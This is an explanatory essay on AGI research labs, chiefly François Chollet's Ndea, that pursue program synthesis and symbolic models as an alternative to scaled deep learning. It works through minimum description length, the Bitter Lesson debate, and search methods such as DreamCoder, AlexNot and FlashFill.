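# Proposals for AGI research labs built on symbolic models instead of scaled deep learning

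## Symbolic models, scaled deep learning and the reasons for choosing between them

Most of the money and talent in artificial intelligence (AI) goes into making neural networks larger and training them for longer. A few founders have set up laboratories to pursue a different approach. They expect general intelligence to come from short, explicit programs or rules that a machine finds for itself. The current example is Ndea, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop announced in January 2025. Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and later devised the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that each follow a new rule the solver must infer. In April 2026 Ndea quoted him describing its work as an "alternative to Deep Learning itself" (deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers). Researchers on both sides aim to build artificial general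 intelligence (AGI), which Chollet defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently.

### Two kinds of model

In machine learning, a model is whatever the machine uses to get from an input to an output. A parametric model has a fixed form and a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the equation y = ax + b, for example, the parameters a and b determine which line it describes. A neural network is also a parametric model. Its designers choose the layers in advance, each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the values of billions of parameters determine the output. A symbolic model instead consists of explicit discrete structure, such as a formula, a set of logical rules or a program like "multiply x by 3 and add 1".

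Engineers train parametric models by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the models' numbers in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose the line y = ax + b starts at a = 2 and b = 0, and the goal is to learn the rule 3x + 1. For the input 2, the line gives 4 but the correct output is 7, so the squared error is 9. The slope of that error is −12 with respect to a and −6 with respect to b. Both slopes are negative, so raising either number reduces the error, and raising a reduces it twice as fast. Raising each number by a hundredth of the size of its slope makes a 2.12 and b 0.06, which brings the output to 4.3 and the squared error down to 7.29. Over many examples and many small steps, the line settles at a = 3 and b = 1. The same procedure works for billions of parameters because one backward pass through a network gives the slope for each of them.

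Scaling means improving a neural network chiefly by giving it more parameters, data and computation. Its advocates point to "scaling laws", measured regularities in which performance improves predictably as models and datasets grow. Chollet counters in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that the usual benchmarks are in effect memory tests, so cramming more questions and answers into a model was bound to raise its scores.

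Gradient descent can adjust the constants in a program but not its structure, which is made of discrete symbols. Replacing the multiplication sign in the rule 3 × x + 1 with a plus sign gives a different program, 3 + x + 1, and there are no intermediate symbols between × and + to provide a slope to follow. A search could instead change one symbol at a time and keep whatever lowers the error, but the error is a poor guide to how close a program's symbols are to the right ones. The program 3 + x + 1 is one symbol away from the right rule and misses by 17 when x is 10, while x + x + x + 1 gets every answer right and looks quite different. According to *Symbolic Regression via MDLformer-Guided Search*, this mismatch is why existing methods that look for a formula to fit some data have a low success rate. Formulas with similar curves can have completely different symbolic forms, so the error does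 not fall steadily as the search approaches its target.

Finding a program requires searching through candidates, and the number of candidates grows very quickly as programs get longer. Automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a handful of input-output examples, is called program synthesis. Ndea hopes to find a method, "symbolic descent", that would do for symbolic models what gradient descent does for neural networks.

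### Minimum description length

Low error is not enough to pick out a good program, since many programs fit any small set of examples perfectly, including the useless program that merely lists them. The usual remedy is the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total encoding of model plus data. Ferré, in *MDL-based Model Learning*, applies it to Chollet's puzzles and splits the total into the standard two parts:

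L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down whatever the model leaves unexplained.

Suppose a sender has to transmit ten outputs, each an 8-bit number, to a receiver who already knows the inputs, 1 to 10. The outputs are 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19, 22, 25, 28 and 31. Listing them takes 10 × 8 = 80 bits. The sender could instead transmit the rule 3 × x + 1. In a language of 16 symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits, and the rule has five symbols, so L(model) is 20 bits. The rule reproduces all ten outputs exactly, so L(data given model) is zero and the total is 20 bits instead of 80. Unlike the list, the rule also predicts an eleventh output, 34.

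If the sixth output were 20 instead of 19, the sender could keep the rule and append a correction, using 4 bits to identify which of the ten outputs is wrong and 8 bits to give the right value. L(data given model) would rise to 12 and the total to 32, still far below 80. (A strict accounting would add a few bits for the length of the rule and the number of corrections.) A longer rule that also produced the 20 would be better only if its extra symbols took fewer bits than the 12-bit correction, which here allows at most two extra symbols. Otherwise, under the principle, the 20 counts as noise. With five exceptions, the total would reach 80 bits and the rule would save nothing.

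There is reason to trust a short rule that fits the data, because it almost certainly does not fit by luck. This language has only about a million five-symbol strings (16 to the fifth power, or 2 to the 20th), but there are 2 to the 80th possible lists of ten 8-bit numbers. If the outputs were random, the chance that any five-symbol rule would fit them would be at most one in 2 to the 60th, roughly one in a billion billion. A ninth-degree polynomial can fit any ten points, but its ten coefficients take up the full 80 bits at 8 bits each, so its fit is no evidence that it is the right rule. *(Exhaustive) symbolic regression and model selection by minimum description length* recommends minimum description length for choosing between scientific formulas, because the traditional selection procedures rest on ambiguous and poorly justified assumptions.

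The principle depends on the choice of symbols, which partly determines which rules count as simple. Without a multiplication sign, for example, the rule becomes x + x + x + 1, which takes seven symbols and 28 bits.

Minimum description length does not rule out large networks either, although people sometimes cite it against them. A network of 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to write down, while a training text of, for example, 10 trillion word-pieces at 16 bits each takes 160 trillion. A network that greatly shortens the encoding of such a text saves many times more bits than it takes to write down. Short programs have the advantage when data are scarce or when a compact rule lies behind the data. Chollet thinks such rules exist nearly everywhere. His "kaleidoscope hypothesis" holds that the world's apparent variety comes from recombining a fairly small number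 of "atoms of meaning".

### Why founders leave the main path

Chollet's main reason is the amount of data that deep learning needs. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he gives the example of sorting a list of five numbers. A network can learn to do this from a massive number of examples, but it will still make occasional mistakes, and it needs complete retraining on even more data before it can sort ten. A sorting program in Python takes a few lines and works on lists of any length. Ndea's founding aim follows from this concern about data. In *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, The Decoder quoted Chollet's hope of a system that learns "at least as efficiently as people". The sorting example favors the symbolic side, because the Python was written by a person who already understood sorting, whereas a machine would have to find that program among all the other possible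 ones.

His second reason is that symbolic models generalise better beyond the training data. He says a network trained on hundreds of thousands of written-out sums reaches very high accuracy but never 100 per cent, because it estimates answers from its training examples and never learns the procedure of carrying digits. A rule like 3x + 1 works as well at x = 1,000,000 as at x = 10. Chollet grants that the line is blurry, since a big enough network can imitate a discrete program, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. But he objects that this is wasteful and that the imitation breaks easily.

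In the same chapter, written in or after March 2025, Chollet went much further and claimed that language models were helpless with any problem that had no direct equivalent in their training data. That claim has not held up, and Chollet himself gave a milder account in March 2026 on the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he credited reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering) with a sudden jump on his first puzzle test, and said that AI agents had since saturated the second. He attributed the later success to training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and not necessarily to greater intelligence. The remaining argument is mostly about efficiency, meaning how much data and computation a system needs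 to learn something new.

Cost is the easiest part of that argument to measure. Ferré's *MADIL* (2025) proposes a program-search method guided by description length as an alternative to language models, whose gains on Chollet's puzzles came with extensive pretraining and high computing costs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. They estimate that this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the best contest entries of 2025, which had similar scores on the private puzzles. Both scores are low, however, and the comparison does not show what a program search would cost on the other 87 per cent of the puzzles, if it could solve them at all.

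Case and Danger are also good examples of the wish for readable models. A person can read every step of AlexNot's reasoning, and can check a rule such as 3x + 1 in a way that nobody can check a billion parameters. This benefit depends on the model staying short, because few people would call a million lines of machine-written rules readable, even though the rules would be explicit.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made the broadest case against relying on neural networks alone. His best-known papers on the subject, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) and *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), came out more than two years before ChatGPT. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) restates the critique and cites both. On this view, neural networks need too much data for the many fields where data are scarce, handle hierarchical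 reasoning badly, cannot easily take in what experts already know, fail when conditions drift from those of the training data, and can produce outputs that break a rule the user cares about. It is also hard to see how they reach an answer.

Of these criticisms, the one about reasoning has held up worst. Belle and Marcus support it with studies published between 2018 and 2025, and the models have improved since then. Higher benchmark scores do little to answer the criticisms that networks are opaque and lack guarantees, because those concern what kind of system a network is.

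Marcus and most of the others do not want to return to pure logic. Belle and Marcus give three reasons that logical AI stalled: nobody could write down complete knowledge of any real domain, few statements about the world are flatly true, and a system has to draw on images and sounds, which logic handles poorly. Chollet illustrates the last point with handwritten digits. A programmer without machine learning might write thousands of lines to count loops and find centres of mass, and recognise perhaps 90 per cent of the digits. These problems explain the interest in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Belle and Marcus give the example of AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model and a symbolic deduction engine work together on olympiad geometry. When Ndea launched, it called program synthesis and deep learning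 "equally important".

### The bitter lesson and the case for more than one bet

The standing objection to these proposals is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who assume their computing power will stay fixed can improve a system only by building in what people know about the problem. But over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human insight.

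Sutton's first case is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the program as brute force. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later continued this trend. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes with networks that have very little knowledge built in. In each case, Sutton writes, building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but later stopped producing gains and even held back progress.

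Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, agents or symmetries and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things. Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis assumes a small number of basic elements, but Sutton would say that there is no end to them. If Sutton is right, the search for a very short model of the world will keep failing however good the search gets.

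Sutton's objection to knowledge that people put in by hand doesn't necessarily apply to a lab whose machine finds the rules for itself. "The Bitter Lesson" names learning and search as two methods that seem to scale without limit, and program synthesis is a form of search. Given more computation, it tries more programs, much as a chess computer tries more moves.

The reply is sound but does not cover the vocabulary. Somebody chose the 16 symbols in the worked example, and including multiplication shortened the answer by 8 bits. AlexNot's search likewise relies on pattern-matchers for the "core knowledge" that people are thought to be born with. Chollet's long-term answer is to have the machine build its own library of reusable parts. Scaled deep learning also has search, since he classes a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a search for a solution at test time. Both sides can even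 claim AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a success. Chollet describes it as a hybrid in which human programmers supplied most of the intelligence by hand-coding the search procedure, while Sutton sees it as a triumph of simple, general principles.

Sutton has since become a critic of language models, which has encouraged people looking for another path. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel asked him whether these models are an instance of the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they partly are, because they use enormous amounts of computation, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. He argued that a language model has no goal in his sense, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world, and that it does not adjust when events turn out differently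 from what it predicted. He also argued that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. He thinks some networks do generalise well because researchers kept adjusting them until they did.

Patel objected that laboratories now add reinforcement learning to language models, and that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said they seemed to have the goal of solving the problems correctly. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves. Patel's argument is stronger on usefulness, but Sutton's point about learning on the job is harder to dismiss. Neither argument gives the symbolic laboratories much support. In the same interview, Sutton listed "symbolic methods" among the systems that depend on human knowledge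 and said that learning and search had beaten them. But he acknowledged that the bitter lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years.

One argument for pursuing the less popular approach applies even while this dispute is unresolved. Ndea said at its launch that the world deserves "every possible direct, unique attempt to build AGI". According to Summify, Chollet said on Lightcone that his own approach had around a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success, and suggested that genetic algorithms or neglected research from the 1970s and 1980s might also produce breakthroughs if they received the resources that language models get. An attempt with those odds can still be worthwhile, because one more laboratory working on scaled deep learning adds little, while a different method might work where scaling fails.

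The value of a second bet on program search depends on how likely scaling is to fail. Suppose scaling has a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI and program search, independently, has 10 per cent. Adding the second bet raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 30 to 37 per cent. If scaling's chance is 80 per cent, the same bet raises the total only to 82. Every success of the scaled models has therefore weakened the argument for a second bet. Ndea also uses deep learning to guide its search, which makes the two bets less independent than this calculation assumes. Still, a program that learned from a handful of examples would be valuable even if scaling reached AGI first, and the bet is small, as Y Combinator's page *Ndea* lists a team of 15.

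## Ndea: a lab for replacing the neural network with a short program

François Chollet worked at Google for about ten years and became widely known there for Keras. According to The Decoder, his research on intelligence was a side project then. In November 2019 he published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a long paper with a formal definition of intelligence and the first ARC puzzles, his practical test of it. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the automation company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, which offered $1 million to get people working on the puzzles. In the launch interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet*, he complained that people in the field were "confusing skill and intelligence."

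That autumn Knoop and Chollet toured more than a dozen American universities, then published the content of their talks as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024). They argued that deep learning would not be enough to win the prize and that program synthesis could supply what was missing. They were probably already planning a company, since Ndea's account on X dates from the same month, October 2024. Chollet left Google in November and announced the lab on 15 January 2025.

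Ndea's name is "idea" with an n, after the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). The founders want AGI mainly for science. Ndea described its longer-term plan as "a factory for rapid scientific advancement" that would invent things and sell them. It rated its chance of success as "low, but not zero".

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's 2019 definition explains why he thinks that scaling aims at the wrong thing. A developer can buy a high score on an ordinary benchmark, either with more training data or with more hand-written rules, so he proposed to measure "skill-acquisition efficiency" instead. Without some weighting factors, his formula is:

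intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The scope is the range of tasks to average over, and Chollet chose the tasks that people can learn to do. For each task, the formula compares what systems needed to reach a given level of skill. Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts, whether from evolution or a programmer. Experience is the relevant new information it then receives. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples do not reveal, and it is high when the test looks very different from the practice.

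Chollet expresses all of these as lengths of the shortest possible program, which ties the definition to minimum description length. Suppose the shortest program for a task takes 1,000 bits, and the shortest program that handles the practice examples supplies only half of those bits. Generalisation difficulty is then 0.5. A quick learner starts with 100 relevant bits and gets the other 900 from experience, so its priors are 0.1, its experience is 0.9 and its score is 0.5. A slow learner with the same priors needs to see the other 900 bits ten times to learn them. Its experience is 9 and its score is 0.5 ÷ 9.1, or about 0.055, although it ends up equally skilled.

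A program with the complete solution built in has priors of 1 and no experience, so it scores 0.5 on this task, the same as the quick learner. Its score falls only when averaged over the scope, because it cannot solve the other tasks. For a similar reason, Chollet does not count a chess program as intelligent, however well it plays. In a 2025 talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

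Nobody can calculate the definition's formula for a real system, because no procedure can find the length of the shortest program in every case. The ARC puzzles are a substitute that gives only a few examples for each rule and requires little knowledge beyond what small children have. An imperfect measure may still be better than none. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang and Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave no definition or test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra.

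### From equal partners to an alternative

In 2025 Ndea planned to combine program synthesis with deep learning. Its website called program synthesis the key to AGI, but said the method needed deep learning to get past its computational bottleneck. Chollet explained the reasoning in a talk that year, in which he distinguished two kinds of abstraction. Neural networks are good at the first, which is noticing that things look alike. He thinks they falter at the second, which is noticing that two things have the same structure even though they look different, and that programs do it well.

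In the proposed design The Decoder describes, a neural network first extracts reusable building blocks from massive datasets and stores them in a library. For each new problem, the network quickly suggests promising candidates, and a discrete search assembles the blocks into a program. If the search finds a useful new block, the system adds it to the library to make later problems easier.

The network's suggestions matter because the number of candidate programs grows quickly with length. The earlier 16-symbol language has 1,048,576 strings of five symbols. If a network correctly predicts from the examples that eight of the symbols will not be needed, only 32,768 strings remain, a thirty-second of the original number. If it discards a symbol that the answer needs, the search will fail. Mark Santolucito of Barnard College has tried a similar method on standard program synthesis problems and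 discussed it on *Abstract Synthesis*, Ndea's podcast about research papers. The method uses machine learning to remove unhelpful symbols before the search begins, and it improved running times by about 50 per cent. That gain is useful, but each symbol added to a program's length multiplies the number of candidates by 16, which soon outweighs it.

By March 2026 Chollet was describing a more radical idea, replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs, which he discussed on Lightcone, a podcast by the startup investor Y Combinator. Ndea later quoted him as saying that the lab was trying to build "a new branch of machine learning". According to Summify, he said Ndea wanted to rebuild all of machine learning on a different foundation, in which the learner produces the smallest symbolic model that explains the data, and was not working on code generation, coding agents or another layer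 on top of language models.

Ndea's approach had probably changed less than the slogans suggest. In February 2026 it was advertising a job in "Search Guidance" for someone with experience in search using deep learning or reinforcement learning, and its profile on X still read "Deep Learning-guided Program Synthesis". Its Y Combinator page still lists merging the two methods as the first goal. So Ndea evidently still uses neural networks to search for programs. The change is in the finished product. The 2025 design included a permanent neural network for pattern recognition, whereas a true alternative to deep learning would have to do without one, or at least leave it very little to do. The range of uses has also grown, because an alternative to deep learning has to handle every kind of data that deep learning handles now.

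### What symbolic descent might be

Chollet has explained what symbolic descent is for but not how it works. Ndea has not published an algorithm, the language the models are written in, or any comparison with existing methods.

Programs have no slope to follow, and their error is a poor guide, so symbolic descent would need some other quantity that falls steadily as the program gets closer to the right one. If Ndea has found one that works across many kinds of problem, it has solved the central difficulty of the field. Otherwise, symbolic descent is a new name for program search guided by a neural network.

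A published method for finding formulas suggests what the missing quantity could be. *Symbolic Regression via MDLformer-Guided Search* trains a neural network to estimate the length of the shortest formula for a set of data. For example, the rule 3 × x + 1 has five symbols. If the search first builds 3 × x and treats it as a new variable, u, the outputs are u + 1, which has three symbols. Adding the 1 gives a piece that equals the output, so the remaining formula is a single symbol. The remaining length falls with each correct step, from five to three to one, but does not fall after a false start such as x × x. This makes it possible to see that the search is on the right track long before any candidate fits the data.

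There is no evidence that Ndea uses this method. In the example, the estimate also comes from a neural network, which is reliable only for the kinds of formula it was trained on. A guide for programs in general would have to judge programs unlike any in its training data, and Chollet's complaint about deep learning is that networks do this badly.

### The 10,000-line core

Chollet's boldest claims come from the same interview. According to a machine-made paraphrase by Summify, he said AGI could arrive as early as 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh ARC test, and might turn out to be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that operates on a large knowledge base (a store of facts and rules). The wording is not his, and the figures call for some caution, since the paraphrase misspells the lab's name as "NDIA". Y Combinator's chapter list for the Lightcone episode includes "AGI by 2030?"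 and "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?".

The same paraphrase applies the 10 to 15 per cent odds to "immediate success", so it is unclear what period Chollet meant. If the odds run to 2030, he thinks somebody else will probably succeed first, perhaps by the approach he rejects.

At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 10,000 lines come to 3.2 million bits. The network of 100 billion parameters in the earlier example takes 1.6 trillion bits, or 500,000 times as much. This comparison is unfair because it leaves out the knowledge base, for which Chollet apparently gave no size. The code for a language model is short too. It only trains and runs the model, and nearly everything the model can do is stored in its parameters. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a well-known teaching version, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines, on top of a large software library.

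So both sides already have a small core with a large body of learned content. The claim is new only if the core can fill its knowledge base from far less data than a network needs, or if the contents are also compact. Under minimum description length, the knowledge base is part of the model, so all of its bits count toward the model's length.

### People, money and output

Ndea is a remote company, and Y Combinator lists it in its Winter 2026 batch, a year after the company's public launch. Its funding is uncertain. Standout, a job-matching site, lists $43.5 million in seed funding, but Ndea's website and Y Combinator page give no figure. The law firm Fenwick reports that it represented another company, Samaya AI, in a round of exactly $43.5 million led by the venture capital firm NEA. A directory that gathers its data automatically could have confused NEA with Ndea. That is only a guess,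 but the figure for Ndea is too uncertain to rely on.

Even if the figure of $43.5 million is right, it is tiny by the standards of the industry. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware, or $43.5 million every 56 minutes. Much of that money pays for data centres that serve customers, so this is not a comparison of research budgets. But a lab that looks for short programs may not need much. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, $43.5 million would pay a staff of 15 for almost six years, with nothing left for computers.

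Ndea has few public results so far. Between January and June 2026, the posts on its X account were mostly about podcast episodes, with one job advertisement and no research results. No paper, benchmark score or demonstration of symbolic descent has come to light since the March interview. This is weak evidence of failure, since Ndea is a private company that launched less than two years ago and may prefer to keep its method secret. But outsiders can't check whether the method works.

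Papers that first appeared before Ndea's launch best show the staff's thinking. Céline Hocquette works on inductive logic programming, in which a machine learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Her *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis* (2024), written with Andrew Cropper, is about how to present a problem to such a learner.

Suppose a machine is given the list 5, 8, 2, 9 and the result 5, 8, 7, 9, along with a few similar cases, and has to find the rule. The usual approach is to search for one function that turns the whole input into the whole output, which here means taking the first two items, attaching a 7, skipping the third item and attaching the rest. Hocquette and Cropper instead break the example into separate facts, such as "the input has 5 in position 1" and "the output has 5 in position 1". The machine can then learn two small rules: the output has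 a 7 in position 3, and it matches the input in every other position.

Two small rules are much easier to find than one large function. With 20 possible operations, there are 64 million ways to chain six of them together. If the same job splits into two rules of three operations each, and the machine can search for them separately, there are only 16,000 candidates. Ndea reports large improvements in scalability and generalisation on lists, strings of text and ARC-style puzzles. The method achieved this using a general-purpose learner, without tricks tailored to each kind of puzzle, which partly answers Sutton's worry about built-in human knowledge. However, it helps only when the job can be split. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous result may have no small rules to find separately.

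Clément Bonnet, also on the staff, comes from neural network research. In *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), he and Matthew Macfarlane trained a network to represent each program as a point in a continuous space. For a new puzzle, the system uses gradients to move the point until the output fits the examples. This gets around the missing slope by giving up explicit programs, since nobody can read a point in that space as code. Hocquette and Bonnet have taken opposite approaches to the same difficulty, and Ndea, which employs both, is presumably still open to either.

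### Would a symbolic learner need less data?

The main promise of Ndea's approach is that a learner would need only a few examples. For a rough estimate of how many, suppose that each example has an 8-bit output and that wrong programs behave like random guesses. Each example then rules out all but about one in 256 wrong programs. The language above has about a million five-symbol rules, so three examples will usually single out the right one. A 10,000-bit program would take about 1,250 examples, and a billion-bit program about 125 million. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program. Symbolic learners therefore need little data only when a short program exists and their language can express it.

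Arithmetic is a favourable case for program search. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small neural network on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums, or about 3,800. It first memorised them, and only much later learned a general method that uses sines and cosines. A program search that had addition and remainders among its basic operations could find the rule from a handful of sums.

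But somebody had to put remainders into the vocabulary. Chollet's own formula counts this against the system, because it adds priors and experience together, and a well-chosen vocabulary only moves information from experience to priors. The 2025 design has the same weakness, because its library of building blocks was to come from massive datasets. Such a system might learn a new task from three examples but, like a language model, still have needed an enormous amount of data beforehand.

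PoE-World, a system that Wasu Piriyakulkij of Cornell University discussed on Ndea's podcast, shows both the attraction and the difficulty of this approach. It learns how a video game works as a set of small programs, each of which describes one causal rule. It weights each program by its estimated reliability and combines them to predict what will happen next. From only a few demonstrations, it built working simulators of Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, which is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning. However, the two parts of the job that usually take the most data were handled elsewhere. The system received each scene as a list of objects, so it did not have to pick them out of the pixels, and a language model wrote the programs.

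The search for a short program looks least promising in perception and language. Nobody has found a short rule for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph. One may not exist, because what makes something look like a cat could be thousands of small regularities with no common principle. Much of language is arbitrary in the same way. Nothing about dogs explains why English speakers call them "dogs", so a learner has to pick up each word separately.

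In *Humans Store About 1.5 Megabytes of Information During Language Acquisition* (2019), Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly word meanings and very little grammar. Both sides can use this result. The total is about four times the size of Chollet's 10,000 lines, and by the rough count above it would take at least 1.6 million examples to learn. But it is also more than 100,000 times smaller than the 100-billion-parameter network, and the small share taken up by grammar is consistent with a compact core and a large store of facts. The estimate does not cover the ability to recognise a dog by sight, which may well take many more bits.

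The obvious reply is to leave perception to neural networks, as Antonia Wüst of TU Darmstadt does in work she presented on the same podcast. A model trained on images and text identifies what is in a set of pictures, and a program search then looks for the rule that the pictures have in common. This is sensible engineering and close to Ndea's 2025 plan, but it fits poorly with the 2026 plan. If a large network still handles perception, the system still depends on the large amount of data needed to train it, and symbolic descent replaces only part of deep learning. For symbolic models to handle perception too, Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis would have to hold for photographs and speech, and nobody has shown that it does.

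*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that training a neural network is already a workable form of program search. It describes the thinking behind this hypothesis as widespread among researchers at the leading labs. Nanda's network fits this idea, since it eventually found a general method for its sums. If the hypothesis is right, networks can find programs too, so Ndea's advantage has to come from finding them with less data and computation.

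ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions and counts how many actions it needs, which is a fairly direct measure of learning efficiency. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human in ARC Prize's own evaluation. The model also kept a compact symbolic description of each game as it played, including details such as the lengths of the moving parts and which control did what. Marcus (2026), who had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but cautioned that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

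Astra supports Chollet's view that short symbolic models are a good way to understand something new, but it is also evidence that building them doesn't require abandoning deep learning. Ndea could still offer a learner that builds such models without first training on a large share of all human writing.

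## How a machine can learn by searching for programs: DreamCoder and AlexNot

Ndea has not published its method, but other researchers have built complete systems that learn by searching for programs. DreamCoder, a 2020 system mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a small neural network to guide the search. AlexNot, from 2026, has no neural network.

Both are hindered by the number of possible programs. A language of 16 symbols has about a million programs of five symbols (16⁵) and about 10²⁴ programs of twenty (16²⁰). A computer that tests a million programs a second would take about a second to test all the short ones and 38 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe, to test the longer ones. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could only handle programs two or three symbols longer. So although search does improve with computation,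 as Sutton argued, more computation helps little here until something narrows the search.

### Narrowing the search

The simplest method is enumeration. The machine generates candidate programs from shortest to longest, runs each one on the examples, and stops at the first that gets every output right. That program is the shortest one that fits the examples, so it is also the best one under the minimum description length principle when the data contain no errors.

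But much of the effort goes into checking meaningless strings. Suppose that 12 of the 16 symbols stand for numbers and the other four are arithmetic signs. A string like "+ × 3 x −" means nothing, because only strings that alternate numbers and signs make a formula. That leaves 27,648 of the million five-symbol strings (12³ × 4²). In richer languages, programmers get the same effect with types, which are labels that record whether a function takes a number, a list or a piece of text. The search then never tries to reverse a number or take the square root of a word. Such rules exclude a larger share of longer strings. The alternation rule leaves only about one in 4.7 million of the 19-symbol strings, but checking those would still take the same computer around 500 years.

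A search can also rule out whole families of programs by deduction from the examples. If one of the outputs is 7, no program that ends by doubling a whole number can be right, whatever steps come before the doubling. Someone has to work out deductions like this for each operation in the language, which is practical for twenty operations but much harder for a general programming language.

Types and deductions remove only programs that cannot be right. A neural network can narrow the search further by estimating which programs are likely. Given the examples, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and the search tries the most probable programs first. Suppose the network gives each correct symbol a probability of one half. A twenty-symbol program then has a probability of one half multiplied by itself twenty times, or about one in a million. Since the probabilities of all the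 programs add up to one, at most about a million programs can be that probable. The search must therefore reach the right one within about a million tries, which takes about one second instead of 38 billion years.

This is a huge gain from a guide that gives each correct symbol a probability of only one half. But the number of tries still grows exponentially with program length. The guide lets the search reach programs four times as long in the same number of tries (16⁵ = 2²⁰). A 100-symbol program would again be hopeless, at up to 2¹⁰⁰ tries. The search is also much slower with a worse guide. If each correct symbol gets a probability of a quarter, the twenty-symbol program can take a trillion tries, or nearly 13 days. However, because the guide only ranks symbols, the search can recover from a mistake, unlike in Santolucito's method, which removes symbols before the search starts. If the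 guide gives one needed symbol a probability of one in a thousand instead of one half, the search takes up to 500 times as long but still finds the program.

*MOSAIC-SR* (2026), a paper about recovering scientific equations from data, distinguishes systems in which a network writes the whole answer from those in which the network only supplies hints and an explicit search builds the final equation. DreamCoder is of the second kind.

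One remedy for a neural guide's weakness on unfamiliar programs is to run the unfinished program and give the network the result. For example, if a search for the rule 3x + 1 has reached 3x, its output is 3, 6, 9 where it needs 4, 7, 10, which makes it fairly obvious that the next step is to add 1. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested this method, called execution-guided synthesis, in a controlled experiment on combining known operations in new ways. It beat every other method in the comparison, including test-time fine-tuning, in which a network adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. The results also suggested that fine-tuning mainly draws out what the network had already learned. This is encouraging for guided search, because a guide that only has to judge the next step may be able to handle an unfamiliar program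 made of familiar steps.

Guided search can also leave most problems unsolved. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a guided solver that outperformed brute force by a factor of 235 but solved only 3.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first ARC test. If that factor refers to the number of candidates, it is equivalent to searching programs slightly less than two symbols longer in a language of 16 symbols.

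### FlashFill, a success in a narrow language

Program search has been in everyday use for years in Microsoft Excel. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and a feature called FlashFill finds a program and uses it to fill in the rest of the column. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the small language these programs are written in, which has limited forms of text pattern, condition and loop. It also describes an algorithm that finds programs in that language in a fraction of a second.

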